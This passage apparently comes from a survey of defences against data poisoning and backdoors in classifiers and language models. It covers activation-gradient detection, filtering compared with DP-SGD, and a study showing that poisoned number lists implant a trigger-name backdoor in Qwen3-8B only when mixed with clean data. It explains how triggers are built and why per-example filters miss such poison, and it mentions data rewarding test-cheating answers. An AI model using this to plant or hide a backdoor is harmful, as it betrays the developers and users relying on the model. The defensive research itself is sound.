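*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different gradient for image classifiers. It computes how the network's score for an image's label changes with the activations, which are the values an intermediate layer produces for that image.

Unlike the gradient of the loss, this gradient doesn't contain the network's error as a factor, and the method uses only its direction. The method can therefore still work after the network has learned the backdoor.

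A backdoored network gives two very different kinds of image the same label: real members of the attacker's class and images with the trigger. Yuan and colleagues reason that the network must reach that label in different ways, which should appear as different gradient directions. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data, including any poison.
2. In each class, take a verified clean image as a reference and find the image whose gradient points furthest away from the reference's.
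3. Flag a class if its gradients are spread between these two directions much more than in other classes.
4. In a flagged class, delete the images whose gradients point almost the same way as the furthest one. Repeat this on the remaining images, and stop where further rounds hardly change the distribution of scores.

Step 4 scores each image by

s = (1 − cos a) / ((1 − cos a) + (1 − cos b))

where a is the angle between the image's gradient and the furthest one, and b is the angle between the image's gradient and the reference. The method deletes images with s below 0.05. If an image's gradient has a cosine of 0.99 with the furthest gradient and −0.5 with the reference, s is 0.01 / 1.51, or 0.007, so the method deletes it. If the cosines are −0.4 and 0.95, s is 0.97 and the image stays.

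With ten verified clean images per class, the method found an average of 96.66% of the poison across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean images. Across eight attacks on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found 99.92% of the poison and wrongly flagged 0.14% of the clean images. These tests used 10% poison, or 5% when the poison had correct labels. After Yuan and colleagues retrained on the filtered CIFAR-10 data, the success rates of nine attacks fell from 66–99.8% to 0.01–9.7%. Accuracy changed by −2.5 to +0.3 points.

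The method was weaker against an attacker who blended a faint trigger into images that already belonged to the attacker's target class. One such attack succeeded 88% of the time, and the standard version of the detector found none of its poison. Using the 200 furthest gradients instead of one raised recall to 99.96% and wrongly flagged 0.86% of clean images. With a fainter trigger that worked 51% of the time, the 200-gradient version found 99.5% of the poison but also flagged 11% of clean images. A defender would have to choose this version before knowing about the attack.

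### Filtering compared with gradient shaping

Unlike DP-SGD, a filter needs a threshold. It works only if the scores of poisoned and clean examples form two separate groups and the defender can place the threshold between them without knowing which examples are poisoned. Zhao and colleagues tried their score on other layers of the same model. For one layer in the middle of the network, the best possible threshold gave an F1 of 95.4%, but the automatic threshold gave 18.2%, the result of deleting the entire dataset. The best threshold also varied between language models, from about 0.70 to about 0.80.

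Filtering also needs an extra pass over the data. Spectral entropy takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a seven-billion-parameter model, so a dataset of 5,000 examples takes a few minutes and a million examples would take between six and 14 hours on similar hardware. The method of Yuan and colleagues costs more, because the defender has to train a whole network on the poisoned data, and then another on the filtered data. (Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, leave the training data alone and use gradients to find trigger words in the inputs to a finished model.)

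In return, the final training run needs neither noise nor per-example clipping, so the developer can use any optimiser at its normal speed and avoid the loss of accuracy that noise causes. Filtering can also remove a large group of similar poisoned examples, whose clipped gradients would still add up under DP-SGD.

Filtering and DP-SGD also fail differently. If the filter misses a poisoned example, that example affects training at full strength, whereas DP-SGD would still limit its effect. The model learns nothing from a clean example that the filter deletes, unless someone restores it, but still learns a little from one that DP-SGD clips. Neither filter has a proof that covers new attacks.

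Developers could use both filtering and DP-SGD. In the Llama sentiment experiment, DP-SGD stopped nearly all attacks with 67 poisoned records but only about half with 673. A filter that removed 90% of the 673 records would leave about 67, few enough for DP-SGD to stop nearly all attacks. The filter would need a different score for single-token answers.

The privacy guarantee still holds for this combination if the filter scores each example separately, using a fixed model and a fixed threshold, because changing one training example then changes at most one example in the filtered data. An automatic threshold depends on all the scores, so changing one example could move the threshold and alter which other examples remain, which the standard guarantee wouldn't cover.

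### Poison that works only when mixed with clean data

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned examples have almost no effect alone but implant a backdoor when combined with clean examples. In their main experiment, they told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only lists in a strict format, so the training data contained no German words. Then they fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German.

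When 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users were added to the poisoned ones, the model answered 72% of ordinary questions from "Michael" in German and none from anyone else in German. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect. With 30,000 examples in total, the backdoor worked best when 30% were poisoned and did not work when all were poisoned.

The same pattern appeared in other settings:

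| Training data | Unwanted behaviour | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated bird names | Answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Solutions that cheat a grading test, requested by a special prompt | Harmful answers under that prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Patched digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

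Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always appear together, so training could link the German to either. The task is the stronger feature, so training links the German mostly to the task, which ordinary questions don't contain. Clean examples contain the task without the German, so their gradients push the task's weight back. This leaves an error on the poisoned examples that training can reduce only by changing the name's weight.

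In the regression model, the share of the behaviour that the trigger produces is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q · n_c))

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists changes to the weights of the task and the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 0.76. The formula leaves out the optimiser, which mattered: in a version with the smaller model Gemma-3-4b, the backdoor appeared with an adaptive optimiser but never with plain SGD.

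These results limit what a defender can learn by judging examples one at a time. Someone who fine-tuned a model on the 5,000 lists alone would conclude that they were harmless. *GradSentry* computes each score on the starting model, so an example gets the same score whatever the rest of the dataset contains. Such a score is enough when the poison has a visible mark, such as an added link. But the poisoned number lists have the same format as the clean ones, so there is no obvious reason for their gradients to be more evenly spread than those of the clean lists. Running the filter on them would show whether their gradients still differ.

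Removing most of the poisoned lists might not be enough either. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B started learning the behaviour at about 500 poisoned lists. A filter that caught 90% of the 5,000 poisoned lists would leave 500, which could still produce a working backdoor.

A detector that uses a model trained on the full mixture can account for the effect of the clean data. The activation-gradient method does this, as do *PoisonSpot*, which tracks each example's influence during training, and the search for high losses in private models. But these methods were designed for other kinds of attack, and a list of numbers contains no obvious sign for any of them to detect. DP-SGD also acts on the full mixture, but the 5,000 lists make up 4.8% of it, close to the share of poison at which DP-SGD failed in the Llama sentiment experiment.
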